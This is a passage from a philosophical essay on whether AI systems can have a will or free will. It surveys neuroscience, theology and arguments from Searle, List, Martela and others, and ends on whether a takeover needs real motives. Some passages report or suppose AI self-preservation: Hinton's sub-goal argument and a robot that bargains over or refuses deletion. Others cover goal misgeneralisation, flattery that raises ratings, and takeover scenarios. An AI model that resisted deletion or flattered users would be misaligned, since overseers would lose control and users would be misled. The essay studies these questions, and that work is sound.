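The same model might produce the word "sing" one time in twenty or never, depending on a setting that an engineer picks. Keshet argues that randomness makes an output unpredictable without making it anyone's own, so the model isn't free just because it could have produced a different word. The same is true of people. If a random event in a woman's brain settled whether she kept a promise, keeping it would be a matter of luck and she would deserve little credit.

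Keshet is right about this, but it doesn't show that the model makes no choice before the sampling program draws a token. Greedy decoding involves no randomness, and the model's probabilities still depend on everything in its input. For example, an agent might write three pages comparing two plans and then give one of them a probability of 99 per cent. If the system deliberates at all, it does so in the computation that produced those pages, and the final draw hardly matters.

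Keshet replies that reasoning of this kind is only more token prediction, and that the system doesn't recognise reasons as reasons. But describing a mechanism accurately doesn't rule out also describing it in terms of reasons. A neuroscientist could in principle describe a judge's deliberation entirely as cells exchanging signals, and the judge would still have weighed the evidence. To support the fourth premise, Keshet therefore needs more than the description of sampling, namely Searle's and Harnad's arguments that nothing in the system has meaning for the system.

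His account of training is also incomplete. He writes that developers use sampling only after training, and that models learn without generating text. This is true when a model learns to predict text, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own attempts at tasks and is trained on the results. That doesn't prove that the model regards those attempts as its own.

Keshet argues against functionalists that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. Most functionalists can agree, as they can about Block's table of conversations. Keshet also accepts compatibilism, the view that an action can be free even if earlier events caused it, as long as the agent responds to reasons. One could partly test whether an agent responds to reasons by telling it that the file it is about to delete is the only copy and seeing whether it stops. Keshet would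 say that an agent that stopped was still following statistical patterns. List, who requires intentional agency, alternatives and control over one's actions, could count its stopping as evidence of a will.

Keshet's conclusion is about blame, and he wants responsibility for AI systems to stay with the people and institutions that design and use them. Whether the systems are dangerous is a separate question, as one of his own examples shows. A person who hurts someone during an epileptic seizure isn't to blame, because the movement expresses no commitment, but a seizure at the wheel of a lorry can still kill people.

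### Having something at stake

According to another argument, machines cannot have goals of their own because they have nothing to lose. It starts from autopoiesis, a term the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined for the way a living system continually produces and maintains itself.

A cell is the simplest example. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes three cellular processes that depend on one another. The cell's metabolism makes large molecules such as proteins. The proteins work only if they fold into the right shapes, which requires carefully controlled conditions inside the cell. The cell maintains those conditions by moving substances through its membrane, which consists of molecules made by its metabolism. If any one of these processes stops, the others soon fail.

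Jaeger argues that this organisation gives the cell the goal of continuing to exist, which nobody assigned to it. Other things then become good or bad for the cell. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison because its survival depends on doing so. Jaeger calls this natural agency and says that it needs no thought or intention. It is much less than a will, since a bacterium doesn't form plans or decide against them. But Jaeger claims that a will can develop only in something that already has such basic goals.

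Unlike a living thing, a program has nothing at stake in whether it keeps running. An engineer can save a copy of it, erase it and reload it years later, and it will run as well as before. It makes no effort to persist, and its instructions, data and hardware all come from outside. Jaeger concludes that an algorithm "cannot want or need anything, because it is not alive".

Jaeger also uses the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as chess, someone has already defined every variable, rule and possible problem. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, and most problems have no clear definition. Jaeger thinks that algorithms always operate in small worlds, even if these are enormous, because people have to put everything into a fixed format before an algorithm can process it. In his view, organisms live in a large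 world and can turn it into definite problems only because some things matter to their survival. A hungry fox, for example, can identify for itself the problem of getting into the henhouse.

The contrast between organisms and machines is less sharp than Jaeger suggests. A language model receives all its input as tokens from a fixed list, but human vision also depends on a limited channel, the roughly one million fibres in each optic nerve. Such a channel can still carry information about an unlimited world. Jaeger would reply that a fox grows its own eyes, while engineers build a robot's camera. That is a real difference, but it doesn't show that a system can learn less through a camera than through eyes. People also now give AI agents loosely defined tasks, such as finding out why customers are leaving. An agent that turns such a task into definite questions is doing some of what Jaeger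 says only organisms can do, although a person chose the task.

A harder problem for the argument is that people sometimes will things that threaten their own survival. A hunger striker who refuses food for a political cause is clearly exercising a will, against her body's drive to maintain itself. Jaeger can answer that only a living being could come to care about a cause, because such commitments grow out of simpler needs. Human commitments may develop that way, but Jaeger would need a further argument to show that nothing could develop them in another way.

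### A machine that had to keep itself going

Jaeger grants that programs can simulate autopoiesis but doubts that a simulation could capture everything about a living system. He argues that a machine with goals of its own would have to generate its own hardware to its own specifications. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and he expects that AGI, if it ever arrives, will come from a biology laboratory. He gives reasons to think such a machine is far off, but he doesn't prove that it is impossible.

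Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, is more open to the idea. He belongs to the enactive school, which traces thinking back to how living things maintain themselves. To survive, a cell has to let in food and energy while keeping itself separate from its surroundings, so it must constantly adjust to its own condition. Di Paolo thinks caring begins with this regulation.

In the Quanta Magazine essay on scary AI stories, he imagines a robot that would meet the same standard. Its skills fade unless it uses them, but using them can make it overheat, and it needs them to keep its temperature and energy at safe levels. It might ask whether a task could wait until tomorrow. He used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it would probably refuse to go to Mars.

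An ordinary agent could also resist being switched off. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the essay's writer that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set sub-goals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. On the enactive view, this differs from caring about survival, because survival is a living thing's first goal and its other goals follow from it.

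The two kinds of self-preservation should produce different behaviour in some situations. Suppose an agent can finish its task only by letting a program delete it afterwards. An agent that values its survival only as a means should finish the task and accept deletion, while Di Paolo's robot should hesitate, bargain or refuse. The robot's behaviour should also change with its condition. For example, it should take fewer risks when its battery is low, even if its instructions stay the same. A test would have to rule out imitation, since language models are trained on many stories about robots that fear death. To do this, researchers could damage the system in ways that its text input doesn't mention and see whether its priorities change.

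An agent that earned money online, rented the servers it ran on and stopped running if it couldn't pay would fall between these cases. It would have something to lose, but it wouldn't make its own parts, so Jaeger would not count it as alive. It is less clear what he should say about its goals. If being able to fail and cease to exist is enough to give a system a stake, the agent has one, but if the system must also build its own body, he needs to explain why that matters.

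Enactivists who accept Di Paolo's robot can claim only that today's machines lack a will, not that no machine could have one. Their view also gives engineers a reason not to build such a robot, because it would care more about continuing to exist than about what its owners wanted. According to the Quanta essay, the robot would probably also be less useful than a language model, and it might want to take over the world or only to talk about the weather.

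### Goals that people supplied

The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022) summarises Landgrebe and Smith's view that "there cannot be a machine will" because every AI application rests on human intentions, including intentions to produce random outputs. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, similarly holds that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them".

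A defender of this argument can extend it to sub-goals. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a trip to Vienna, and the agent starts looking for a cheap night train. On this view, finding the train matters only because the traveller wants to get to Vienna, even though nobody told the agent to look for one and the goal may seem to be its own. Without her, the program would still be sending requests to a railway's website, but nothing would count as success. Human aims therefore make the machine's goals count as goals, as well as prompting them.

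However, if a goal that came from elsewhere can't be someone's own, people have no goals of their own either. Evolution gave us hunger, fear and sexual desire. Parents and teachers gave us a language, and often a religion and an idea of what counts as a good job. If a girl whose parents raised her to be a doctor wants to become one, that desire is still her own.

Machines may differ from humans in a relevant way because engineers have intentions and evolution had none. The philosopher Alfred Mele tested whether this matters in *Free Will and Luck* (2006). He imagined a goddess who knows everything about a world in which earlier events determine later ones. She assembles a fertilised egg so that the resulting man will perform a certain act thirty years later. When the time comes, he thinks the matter over and does it. Some philosophers conclude that he lacks free will because of her plan.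 Others say that he is as free as anyone else in that world, since an identical egg formed by chance would have led to the same life and thoughts. If they are right, a designer's intentions alone don't prevent a machine from having a will.

Another possible difference is that people can turn against the purposes that shaped them. Sexual desire evolved because it led to offspring, yet millions of people use contraception. Machines also depart from their designers' purposes, though in a cruder way. Langosco and colleagues trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin, but when they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. Nobody had wanted it to reach the end without the coin. The agent's behaviour was consistent, and the best way to predict it was to assume that the agent was heading for the end of the level. This counts against the objection that it was malfunctioning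 and had no goal at all. Still, the agent did not consider its designers' aim and then reject it, in the way that a couple can consciously decide against having children.

The remark about random outputs has a similar weakness. An engineer who sets a program to sample at random intends the output to vary, but doesn't intend any particular output. Parents who decide to have a child intend to create a new person who makes decisions, but this doesn't make the child's decisions theirs. AI wouldn't exist without human intentions, but it doesn't follow that everything an AI system does carries out somebody's intention.

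To keep the borrowed-goals argument, its defenders need to explain what makes a goal a person's own, other than where it came from. They usually answer that the goal means something to her, or that her life depends on such goals. Both answers are plausible, but they rely on the arguments from meaning and from life, and the borrowed-goals argument adds little to those.

### The will as a power of the soul

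The Catholic Church has an answer of its own. According to *Antiqua et Nova*, a human being is a unity of body and soul, and the "self-possessed freedom of the will" belongs to the soul. The note distinguishes two sides of human intelligence. One is reason, which works through an argument step by step, and the other is intellect, an intuitive grasp of truth that comes before argument. It also quotes Pope Francis, who said that a machine makes a technical choice among possibilities, while human beings "in their hearts are capable of deciding". (Weizenbaum used the two words the other way round, but he had much the same contrast in mind.)

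The philosophical case for this view goes back to Thomas Aquinas. A hungry dog wants the food in front of it, but a person can also want justice, which she has never seen or touched, because she understands it in general. She can also understand what a triangle is without thinking of one of a particular size. But every physical thing is particular, including any picture of a triangle in her brain. Aquinas concluded that the intellect does not work through a bodily organ, and neither does the will, which pursues what the intellect understands to be good. If he was right, no engineer could make a will by arranging matter.

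James Ross gave a modern version of the argument in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992). A calculator might wear out before it ever handles a number above some enormous limit. Its physical workings would then fit addition, but they would fit equally well a rule that matches addition up to the limit and gives 5 beyond it, so nothing physical about the calculator settles which rule it follows. Ross argued that a person who adds, however, definitely means addition, and concluded that her thinking cannot be a purely physical process.

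Critics reply that everything she has ever calculated also fits the strange rule. She may feel certain that she means addition, but the feeling doesn't show that anything non-physical is involved. A functionalist would say that she means addition because of how she is disposed to extend the rule and correct mistakes, and a machine could have the same dispositions. Followers of Aquinas answer that dispositions are also limited and physical, so they can't determine which rule she means.

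Observing a machine's behaviour can't settle this dispute. If a machine made promises, kept them even when it lost a great deal by doing so, and explained why, a believer could consistently say that it was imitating a will. This is why the Vatican objects to Turing's test, which judges a machine by its responses regardless of how it produces them. A lack of such behaviour doesn't prove that a soul is absent either, since on the Catholic view an unconscious person still has a soul, though she makes no choices that anyone could observe.

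Turing answered the theological objection in theological terms. He thought it limited God's power to say that He could not give a soul to a machine, and he compared building one to having children, since parents also provide a home for a soul they did not create. In Catholic teaching, however, soul and body form a single nature, so the body does not simply house the soul, and a computer is not a living body of the right kind. Jaeger also treats the living body as essential, but finds nothing in life beyond the organisation of matter.

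Some related claims can be tested. *Antiqua et Nova* says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", and researchers could compare a machine's moral judgments with those of thoughtful people. If the machine did well, that would be evidence against this claim but not against the doctrine of the soul.

The Church has not treated the lack of a soul as a guarantee of safety. In his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) warns humanity against building a new Tower of Babel. RNS's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026) reports that he wants to "disarm" AI, which partly means ending the race to build it and preventing technology "from dominating humanity". He is mainly concerned with the power of the few people who own it. *Antiqua et Nova* goes further on the machines themselves. It states that AI pursues goals assigned by humans, then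 immediately warns that people may become less able to keep control as systems learn more independently.

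## Volition as a set of functions

Neuroscientists study the will by recording people's brain activity before simple movements and by examining what goes wrong in patients who have lost control of their actions. They do this without first settling whether the will needs a soul or a living body. If volition turns out to be a set of functions that the brain performs, researchers can ask which of them a machine performs too.

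### Timing the urge to move

In 1965, Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke found that a slow change in voltage appears over the top of the head a second or more before people move at a moment they choose. They called it the readiness potential. Benjamin Libet wanted to know whether people are already aware of an intention to move when the readiness potential begins. On the traditional view of free will, the conscious wish should appear before the readiness potential or along with it, and command the brain to act (Libet, 1999).

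In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) asked students to watch a spot of light that circled a screen every 2.56 seconds. The students flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it, then reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge. A single recording is too noisy to reveal the readiness potential, so the researchers averaged recordings of 40 movements at a time.

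The five students with usable recordings felt the urge about 200 milliseconds (a fifth of a second) before their muscles became active. The readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the urge, or about 800 milliseconds before it in series where the students had planned some of the movements. Libet concluded that the brain can start a voluntary act unconsciously, though he thought a person could still stop it in the last fifth of a second.

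His conclusion depends on what the readiness potential is. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that in this task it mostly reflects random fluctuations in brain activity. In their model, a leaky accumulator, a movement starts when the activity crosses a threshold. At each step, a steady push raises the activity, a leak drains off a fixed share of it, and noise moves it up or down. With invented numbers, a push of 1 unit and a leak of 10 per cent would keep the level near 10, where the two cancel out. If the threshold were 13, it would take a run of upward noise to start a movement. The instruction to move some time soon brings the level close to the threshold but does not determine when it crosses.

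Averaging the recordings then turns noise into a smooth climb. Researchers line up the recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity before it, so every recording they use ends with activity high enough to start a movement. Similarly, if you averaged the temperature over the days before every July day that reached 35 degrees, the average would rise without any preparation for the heat, because warm days tend to follow warm days.

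To test the model, Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task but sometimes played a click, and participants had to press a button as soon as they heard it. The quickest responses followed a slow build-up that had started well before the click, as the model predicted. Participants couldn't have been preparing for a click they didn't expect, so the build-up seems to come and go without any decision to move. In the version without clicks, participants felt the urge 152 milliseconds before pressing, which is about when the model's activity crosses the threshold. If the crossing is the decision, awareness doesn't lag behind it. Schurger and colleagues call Libet's conclusion "unfounded" under their model, but say they have shown only that the readiness potential could be noise.

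Researchers still disagree about what the readiness potential means. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) compared people who chose when to skip a tedious wait with people skipping on instruction. Before self-chosen skips, brain recordings from different trials became more alike, which suggests some consistent preparation. The accumulator model could reproduce this once the researchers assumed that noise decreases before such actions. *Probing for intentions*, a newer study, still describes the potential's meaning as contested.

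Neither account settles whether people have free will. If Libet was right, unconscious activity starts some arbitrary hand movements, but it doesn't follow that months of conscious thought about leaving a job have no effect. The students had also consciously agreed to take part and to move their hands. If Schurger is right, a famous argument against free will loses its main support. But as Keshet argued, the noise that determines when a hand moves is no more a person's own doing than the random draw of a token is a model's. The review *Free Will and Neuroscience* points out that even in Schurger's model, the build-up comes before awareness. None of these experiments tests whether earlier events fully determine what the brain does.

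The experiments weaken the argument that machines have no will because no conscious command starts their actions. Anyone who makes this argument is assuming that a conscious command starts human actions, which researchers are disputing.

### What, when and whether

The neuroscientist Patrick Haggard divides a voluntary act into decisions about what to do, when to do it and whether to do it at all. Suppose a woman at a party gets bored and thinks of leaving (whether). She could slip out or say goodbye to the host, and she decides to say goodbye (what) at the next pause in the conversation (when). Then she sees the host bringing in a cake and decides to stay. Haggard places this last "whether" decision just before the action, and it is close to Libet's idea that people could call off a movement.

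Brain disorders suggest that these functions can fail separately. People with Parkinson's disease start fewer actions of their own accord, and start them more slowly. Some patients with frontal lobe damage pick up and use whatever is in front of them, even when they have no reason to. In anarchic hand syndrome, one hand reaches for things although the patient says she doesn't want it to, so she can still form an intention but can't control the hand.

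In *The Neurocognitive Bases of Human Volition*, Haggard (2019) defines volition as a capacity for action that originates within the agent, particularly action directed at a goal, and says that some other animals share it. Scholars have long disagreed about whether volition consists of a distinct set of mental processes.

An AI agent performs some of these functions. It decides what to do by choosing one command over another, and whether to do it by refusing a request or abandoning a step. It has less control over when to act, because the harness normally carries out each command at once, though some agents can set reminders or schedule jobs for later. A sceptic can accept all this and still say that the agent only produces outputs that look like decisions to us.

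### Predicting a system by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought there was no further question to ask. He distinguished three ways to predict what something, such as a chess computer, will do. From the physical stance, you work out how electricity will flow through its circuits, which is hopeless in practice. From the design stance, you read its program and assume it works as its programmers planned. From the intentional stance, you treat the computer as if it wanted to win and knew the rules, so you expect it to take an undefended queen.

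Dennett defines an intentional system as anything we can predict usefully and in great detail from the intentional stance. This makes it much easier to decide whether machines have beliefs and desires, but many people find it too easy. The definition seems to make agency depend on the observer, as if a computer could acquire goals because somebody found it convenient to describe it that way.

List still uses the intentional stance, but he treats its success as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. Physicists accept that gravity exists on similar grounds, because it explains how things move. On this view, a system either has goals or doesn't, and observers can be wrong about which.

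The change matters for the dispute with Searle and his followers. They can reply to Dennett that he has only redefined the word "goal". To answer List, however, they have to explain why we should think a machine only behaves as though it had goals, when assuming that it has them predicts its behavior so well.

### Three conditions for free will

Free will, for List, takes three things:

- Intentional agency: the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
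- Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action to choose from.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions are the "difference-making causes" of what it does.

In this account, a belief represents how things are, and a desire represents how they should be or ranks outcomes. Neither has to feel like anything, so a system could have free will without being conscious. List takes his conditions for free will from everyday and legal judgments. A court treats a planned assault differently from a blow struck by a sleepwalker, who didn't intend it, and it doesn't ask whether the attacker could break the laws of nature or had chosen his own character.

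Not everyone thinks acting freely requires having alternatives. When ordered to take back his criticism of the Church, Martin Luther supposedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Dennett thought Luther acted freely even if he really couldn't have done anything else. List replies that Luther could have given in but wasn't willing to abandon his values.

Causal control needs the most explaining. Suppose a committee member raises her arm to vote yes. Her intention to vote yes is a difference-making cause of the movement if two statements are true:

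1. If she had not had the intention, she would not have raised her arm.
2. If she had had the intention in other, similar circumstances, she would also have raised it.

If a muscle spasm would have lifted her arm anyway, the first statement is false. If her intention raises her arm only when she happens to be sitting by the window, the second is false.

These tests also show why the exact state of her neurons is a poor candidate for the cause of her vote. If a few cells had fired a moment later, her brain state would have been different, but she would still have voted yes. Her vote depended on her intention, which many slightly different brain states could have carried. Likewise, an accurate description of every electrical charge in a chip may fail to identify what an AI agent's action depended on.

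### Whether a deterministic program can choose

A deterministic program always does the same thing from the same starting state. Even a program that samples usually gets its random numbers from a deterministic formula. A natural objection is therefore that an AI system never has alternatives.

List answers that what is possible for a system depends on the level at which it is described. Suppose a program has four detailed states, where state 1 always leads to state 3 and state 2 always leads to state 4. A coarser description, by goals and beliefs, treats states 1 and 2 as the same, because in both the program wants iron and knows of two mines. In state 3 it goes to the north mine, and in state 4 it goes to the south mine. At the level of goals and beliefs, then, a program that wants iron and knows of two mines can go to either. The same program is deterministic under the detailed description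 but not under the coarser one.

List thinks that agency exists only at the coarser level, so the alternatives that matter to an agent have to be alternatives at that level. This is his reply to a critic who says that the coarser description just leaves out the facts that settle what happens. The critic could add that a tossed coin can also land either way if nobody measures how it was thrown. List can agree about the coin, because it has no goals and so fails the first condition.

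I think the critic has a point about what "could have done otherwise" ordinarily means, but it doesn't distinguish machines from people. If physics is deterministic, the full state of a woman's brain and surroundings also leaves only one possible outcome. Anyone who denies machines free will for this reason must deny it to her as well, or argue that human choices don't follow physical law. In a survey that List cites, almost 60 per cent of philosophers held that free will is compatible with determinism.

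Many compatibilists have defended a simpler account, on which a person could have done otherwise as long as she would have done so if she had wanted to. List (2022), in *Mechanical Choices*, considers this too weak. One familiar problem is that the account implies a man terrified of spiders could pick one up, because he would if he wanted to, even though he may be unable to want to.

A choice can also be predictable. List doesn't like alcohol, so he always orders a non-alcoholic drink in a restaurant. His friends can predict this because they know his reasons.

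### An agent that plays Minecraft

Voyager, a system released in 2023, plays Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and make tools from them. Its designers gave it the broad aim of discovering as many different things as possible. The language model GPT-4 receives a description of the character's surroundings and possessions and proposes a task, such as mining iron when the character has a stone pickaxe. It then writes a short program to carry out the task. If the program fails, Voyager sends the error messages back to GPT-4, which revises the program. Voyager saves the programs that work and reuses them.

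To find out whether Voyager is an intentional agent, researchers could change its situation and see whether the goal of getting iron still predicts what it does. They might block the nearest tunnel or take away the pickaxe. If Voyager dug around the obstacle or made a new pickaxe, that would count in favour of agency, because "it wants iron" would have predicted different actions in different situations. It would count against agency if Voyager kept trying to dig without a pickaxe, or if a short list of fixed rules predicted its behaviour equally well.

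To test for alternatives, the researchers would ask what else Voyager could have done, given its goals and beliefs. The game would let it hunt or build a shelter instead, and the model can write programs for both. It would be evidence of alternatives if Voyager's choice varied sensibly with the situation, so that a starving character looked for food before iron. If the designers had fixed the order of the tasks, Voyager would have little or no choice. Chance differences between two runs with the same setup would also be weak evidence. List and Rabinowicz observe that many people think free will takes more than "picking" an action in an undetermined way, and that the action must stand in the right relationship to the agent.

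Testing for control is easier with Voyager than with a human, because its current task is a piece of text that researchers can edit. They could replace "mine iron" with "build a shelter" and leave everything else alone. If Voyager kept mining iron, the stated task would not be controlling its behavior. They could then restore the original task and vary things that shouldn't matter, such as the weather in the game. If Voyager stopped mining, the task would fail the second test. Researchers need to edit the text, not just read it, because a model can write down a plan that has no influence on what it does next.

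After several failed attempts at a task, Voyager's harness makes it move on to another. This counts against Voyager having full control, because it doesn't decide when to give up the way a person decides to stop looking for her keys.

### Martela's claim about today's agents

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, concludes that agents like Voyager already have what he calls functional free will. An entity has functional free will if we can't understand and predict its behaviour without assuming that it has free will. He doesn't claim that these agents are conscious or have "physical" free will, in which an agent's intentions would change the course of physical events.

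His other example, the Spitenik, is an imaginary killer drone with abilities like those of present-day drones. It can illustrate the conditions but can't be evidence about real machines, so the case for existing agents rests on Voyager. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela says his conclusion applies broadly to current agents that use language models.

The word "need" makes this a strong claim. An engineer can explain from the code why Voyager reads its error messages and why it drops a task after repeated failures, without mentioning any goals. She would find it much harder to explain why it wrote a program to dig downwards at that moment without mentioning its goal of getting iron. Martela seems to be right about this last kind of behaviour, which matters most for volition.

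List agrees with much of this, but his claim is weaker because he offers criteria without declaring that any current system meets them. He also rejects the terminology that divides free will into functional and physical kinds, because it suggests that machines have a lesser version of something people have in full. In his view, free will belongs only to the level at which we describe agents, whether they are people or machines, so there is no physical version for a machine to lack.

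Martela and List also differ on how free will relates to moral responsibility. Martela says that responsibility may move from developers to the AI agents themselves, and that the more freedom people give AI, the more it needs a "moral compass". List treats responsibility as a separate matter that also requires the capacity for moral thought. He thinks great apes probably have free will, for example, but people don't hold them morally responsible.

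### Thermostats, chess computers and companies

If free will requires so little, a thermostat may have it. The thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees, "believes" it is at 18, and so turns on the heating. It even seems to pass the tests for control, since the heating would have stayed off if it had been set lower.

List replies that we should credit a system with free will only when treating it as an agent explains its behaviour clearly better than any alternative does. He says a thermostat fails this test because a strip of metal that bends as it warms explains its behaviour completely. He thinks a chess computer fails too, because it can be described as a fixed rule that assigns a move to every position.

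The reply works for the thermostat but is less convincing for chess. In principle, a rule could cover every position, but nobody can use it to predict a strong program's next move without running the program. Someone who assumes that the program is trying to win can at least predict that it won't give away its queen, which is why Dennett liked the example. List himself notes that if the rule has to refer to what the program is maximising, it may still be a description of a choice. He should probably accept that a strong chess program has a very narrow kind of agency, with one goal and no options except legal moves. This would require little change to his view, because he already allows that judgments of free will may come in degrees.

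He also accepts that companies can have free will. A company has goals, weighs options and acts on its decisions, and economists routinely explain its behavior in those terms. Some readers will take this as proof that the conditions are too weak, while others will see a useful precedent, since people hold a company to its contracts even though it has no feelings or body of its own.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, attribute intention to still simpler systems. They start from a legal definition, under which someone acts with the intention of causing an outcome if she wants it, believes that her act might bring it about and acts because of that belief. The definition doesn't mention planning, so they argue that some programs trained purely by trial and error can have intentions, even though these programs have no model of the world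 and, once trained, only look up what to do in their present situation. People also do many things intentionally without deliberating, such as braking at a red light.

The simplest of these programs lack what List's condition of control requires. Such a program could be just a table that lists an action for each situation. No entry in the table represents a goal, so nobody could change the goal while leaving the program's beliefs as they were, and researchers therefore can't test whether the goal is a difference-making cause. The same is true of Block's table of conversations. A trained network may be different, because something inside it may represent a goal, and researchers can look for it.

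Kaplan raised the related objection that AI systems only respond to input and never begin anything. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant until it wakes. The comparison is imperfect, because the animal wakes without anyone's help. But List also thinks that a military drone could take initiative if it guarded a coastline for a long period and responded to threats its designers never listed.

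### Beliefs and goals that change with the prompt

Intentional agency requires beliefs and goals that are stable enough to explain a series of actions. Language models often give conflicting answers when people reword a question, and may praise a plan in one conversation and condemn it in the next. Emily Bender and colleagues suggested in 2021 that such a model is a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together using statistics about how they combine. If so, the model has no beliefs for its statements to report.

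List answers with Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's argument that training may produce, as a by-product, something that works like belief. Training rewards a model only for predicting text, but an accurate picture of the world helps with that. Whether training actually does this is mostly an empirical question. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that language models' internal activity represented where places are and when events happened. These representations held up when the researchers reworded the prompt.

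This is good evidence that a model can hold some information steadily while its answers vary. It is much weaker evidence about goals, because a model can have a stable map of the world's cities without wanting to go to any of them.

Whether shifting goals are evidence that an agent lacks a will depends on why they shift. If a manager asks her assistant to book a hotel instead of a flight, nobody doubts that he has a will because he switches tasks. Changing course when given a different task doesn't count against an AI agent either. Behaving differently when told to "delete the old files" and "clear out the old files" would be stronger evidence against it, because the goal is the same in both. Wording can affect people's choices too. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that many people reverse their choice between two medical programmes when the same results are described as deaths instead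 of lives saved. But if an agent's goal changed with every rewording, its goals could not explain its behaviour.

Questions about volition may need to be about the whole agent rather than the model alone. On List's account, free will belongs to the whole AI system, not to the device it runs on. An agent includes the model's parameters along with its instructions, memory and tools. With different instructions, the same parameters may form a different agent with different goals, and those goals could stay steady for as long as the agent runs. The test should therefore be whether the agent keeps its goal through surprises, distractions and harmless rewordings within a single long task.

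### Wanting to have one's desires

Even a steady goal may fall short of what people mean by a will. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two drug addicts. The unwilling addict hates her craving and wants to act on her desire to stay clean, but the craving is too strong. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", also takes the drug but has never cared which of his desires moves him. Frankfurt thought caring about this is what makes someone a person, and that a person's will is free when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. He considered animals and very young children wantons, even though they pursue their desires, sometimes cleverly.

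This is one way to describe the relationship between agent and action that List and Rabinowicz say many people expect. It is much harder to meet than List's three conditions. Voyager might meet those conditions, but nothing in its design gives it a view about whether it should want iron.

A chatbot's claim that it wants to be honest is weak evidence of such a view, just as ChatGPT's denial that it has a will is weak evidence that it lacks one. What an agent does about its own tendencies would be better evidence. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied stopped work with time and money left. A later agent might notice this habit in its records and adopt a rule to run one more experiment before finishing. But it might do this only because it wants a good paper and sees that stopping early gets in the way. It would then be correcting a bad habit to serve a goal, which doesn't require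 any opinion about which goals to have.

A better test would involve a desire that is rewarded. For example, an agent might discover that it tends to flatter users and that flattery raises its ratings. Without being asked, it might start checking its drafts for flattery and removing it, and continue when its ratings fall. It would also do this in unrelated tasks and under differently worded instructions. If researchers then found and switched off the internal state that represented its disapproval of flattery, and the checking stopped, they would have applied List's first test for a difference-making cause to a desire about desires.

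The agent would not have to write long reflections on its character to endorse a desire. Ashton and Franklin cite the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who argues that people can endorse a desire quickly and automatically, without deliberating. The absence of such reflections would therefore be weak evidence that an agent did not endorse its desires.

A critic could still say that the agent has two ordinary goals, honesty and high ratings, and that honesty is stronger. Gary Watson raised this difficulty about people in 1975, when he asked why a person's desires about her desires should represent what she really wants any more than her other desires do. The unwilling addict may just have a wish to be healthy that is weaker than her craving. If desires about desires are only ordinary desires competing with others, Frankfurt's standard is less distinctive than it seemed, and machines are closer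 to meeting it. If they are something more, an agent that met the standard could reject the goals its designers gave it as well as its own bad habits.

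## Does a takeover require a real will?

The motive route needs both the premise that no machine can have a will and the premise that a takeover requires one. John Searle defended the second premise in *What Your Computer Can't Know*, published in The New York Review of Books in October 2014. He was reviewing *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that AI far more intelligent than people might destroy them.

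### Searle's case against Bostrom

Searle's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The danger Bostrom describes would come from computers that set out to destroy us from motives of their own.
2. Only a conscious being has real motives.
3. Computers are not conscious.
4. Computers will therefore not rise up and kill us "all by themselves".

The third premise rests on the Chinese room and on a distinction explained in *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (The Hedgehog Review, 2014). Mountains and molecules exist whatever anyone thinks about them, while money and marriage exist only because people treat certain things as money or as a marriage. Searle groups a machine's computation with money. He would say that the voltages in a chip are real but are a calculation only because people interpret them as one. He therefore denied that IBM's computer Deep Blue, which wasn't conscious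 of playing chess, literally beat Garry Kasparov.

Searle thought computers could be dangerous, and he found it easy to imagine someone programming robots to kill every person they saw. Levine's *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* recasts his argument in terms of will: computers have none, so they endanger us only when people misuse them, as people can misuse fire or nuclear reactions.

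Searle also granted that a computer can fly a plane or win at chess without being conscious, because those tasks require only the right behaviour. He thought a malicious superintelligence was different, because its malice would have to be real. He is right if the worry is malice itself, but a machine that could do everything a malicious person would do would be just as dangerous without feeling any malice.

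A commenter in Forumite's online discussion *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022) notes that Searle supports his view by comparing a laptop's spell-checker with human thought. A spell-checker clearly has no motives, but that is little evidence about what motives other programs might have.

Searle went on to write that if the inner processes are wrong, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, replies that this is backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Searle may have been right about how to build an artificial brain, which was his subject, since a machine might behave like a person without having a mind. But behaviour matters to someone crossing the road in front of a self-driving car, who needs to know whether it will stop.

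One of Searle's examples also counts against him. He wrote that a computer model of a heart doesn't pump blood, but an artificial heart does, because it duplicates what a real heart does. Ned O'Gorman replies in The Hedgehog Review that an artificial heart duplicates only some of what a real one does. It can't skip a beat in a moment of terror, for instance, but it can keep a patient alive. Similarly, an AI system might need only some of what a human will does to take over. An agent with access to a bank's computers really does move money, so its actions are more like the artificial heart's than the model's.

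### Brooks and the volition of a vacuum cleaner

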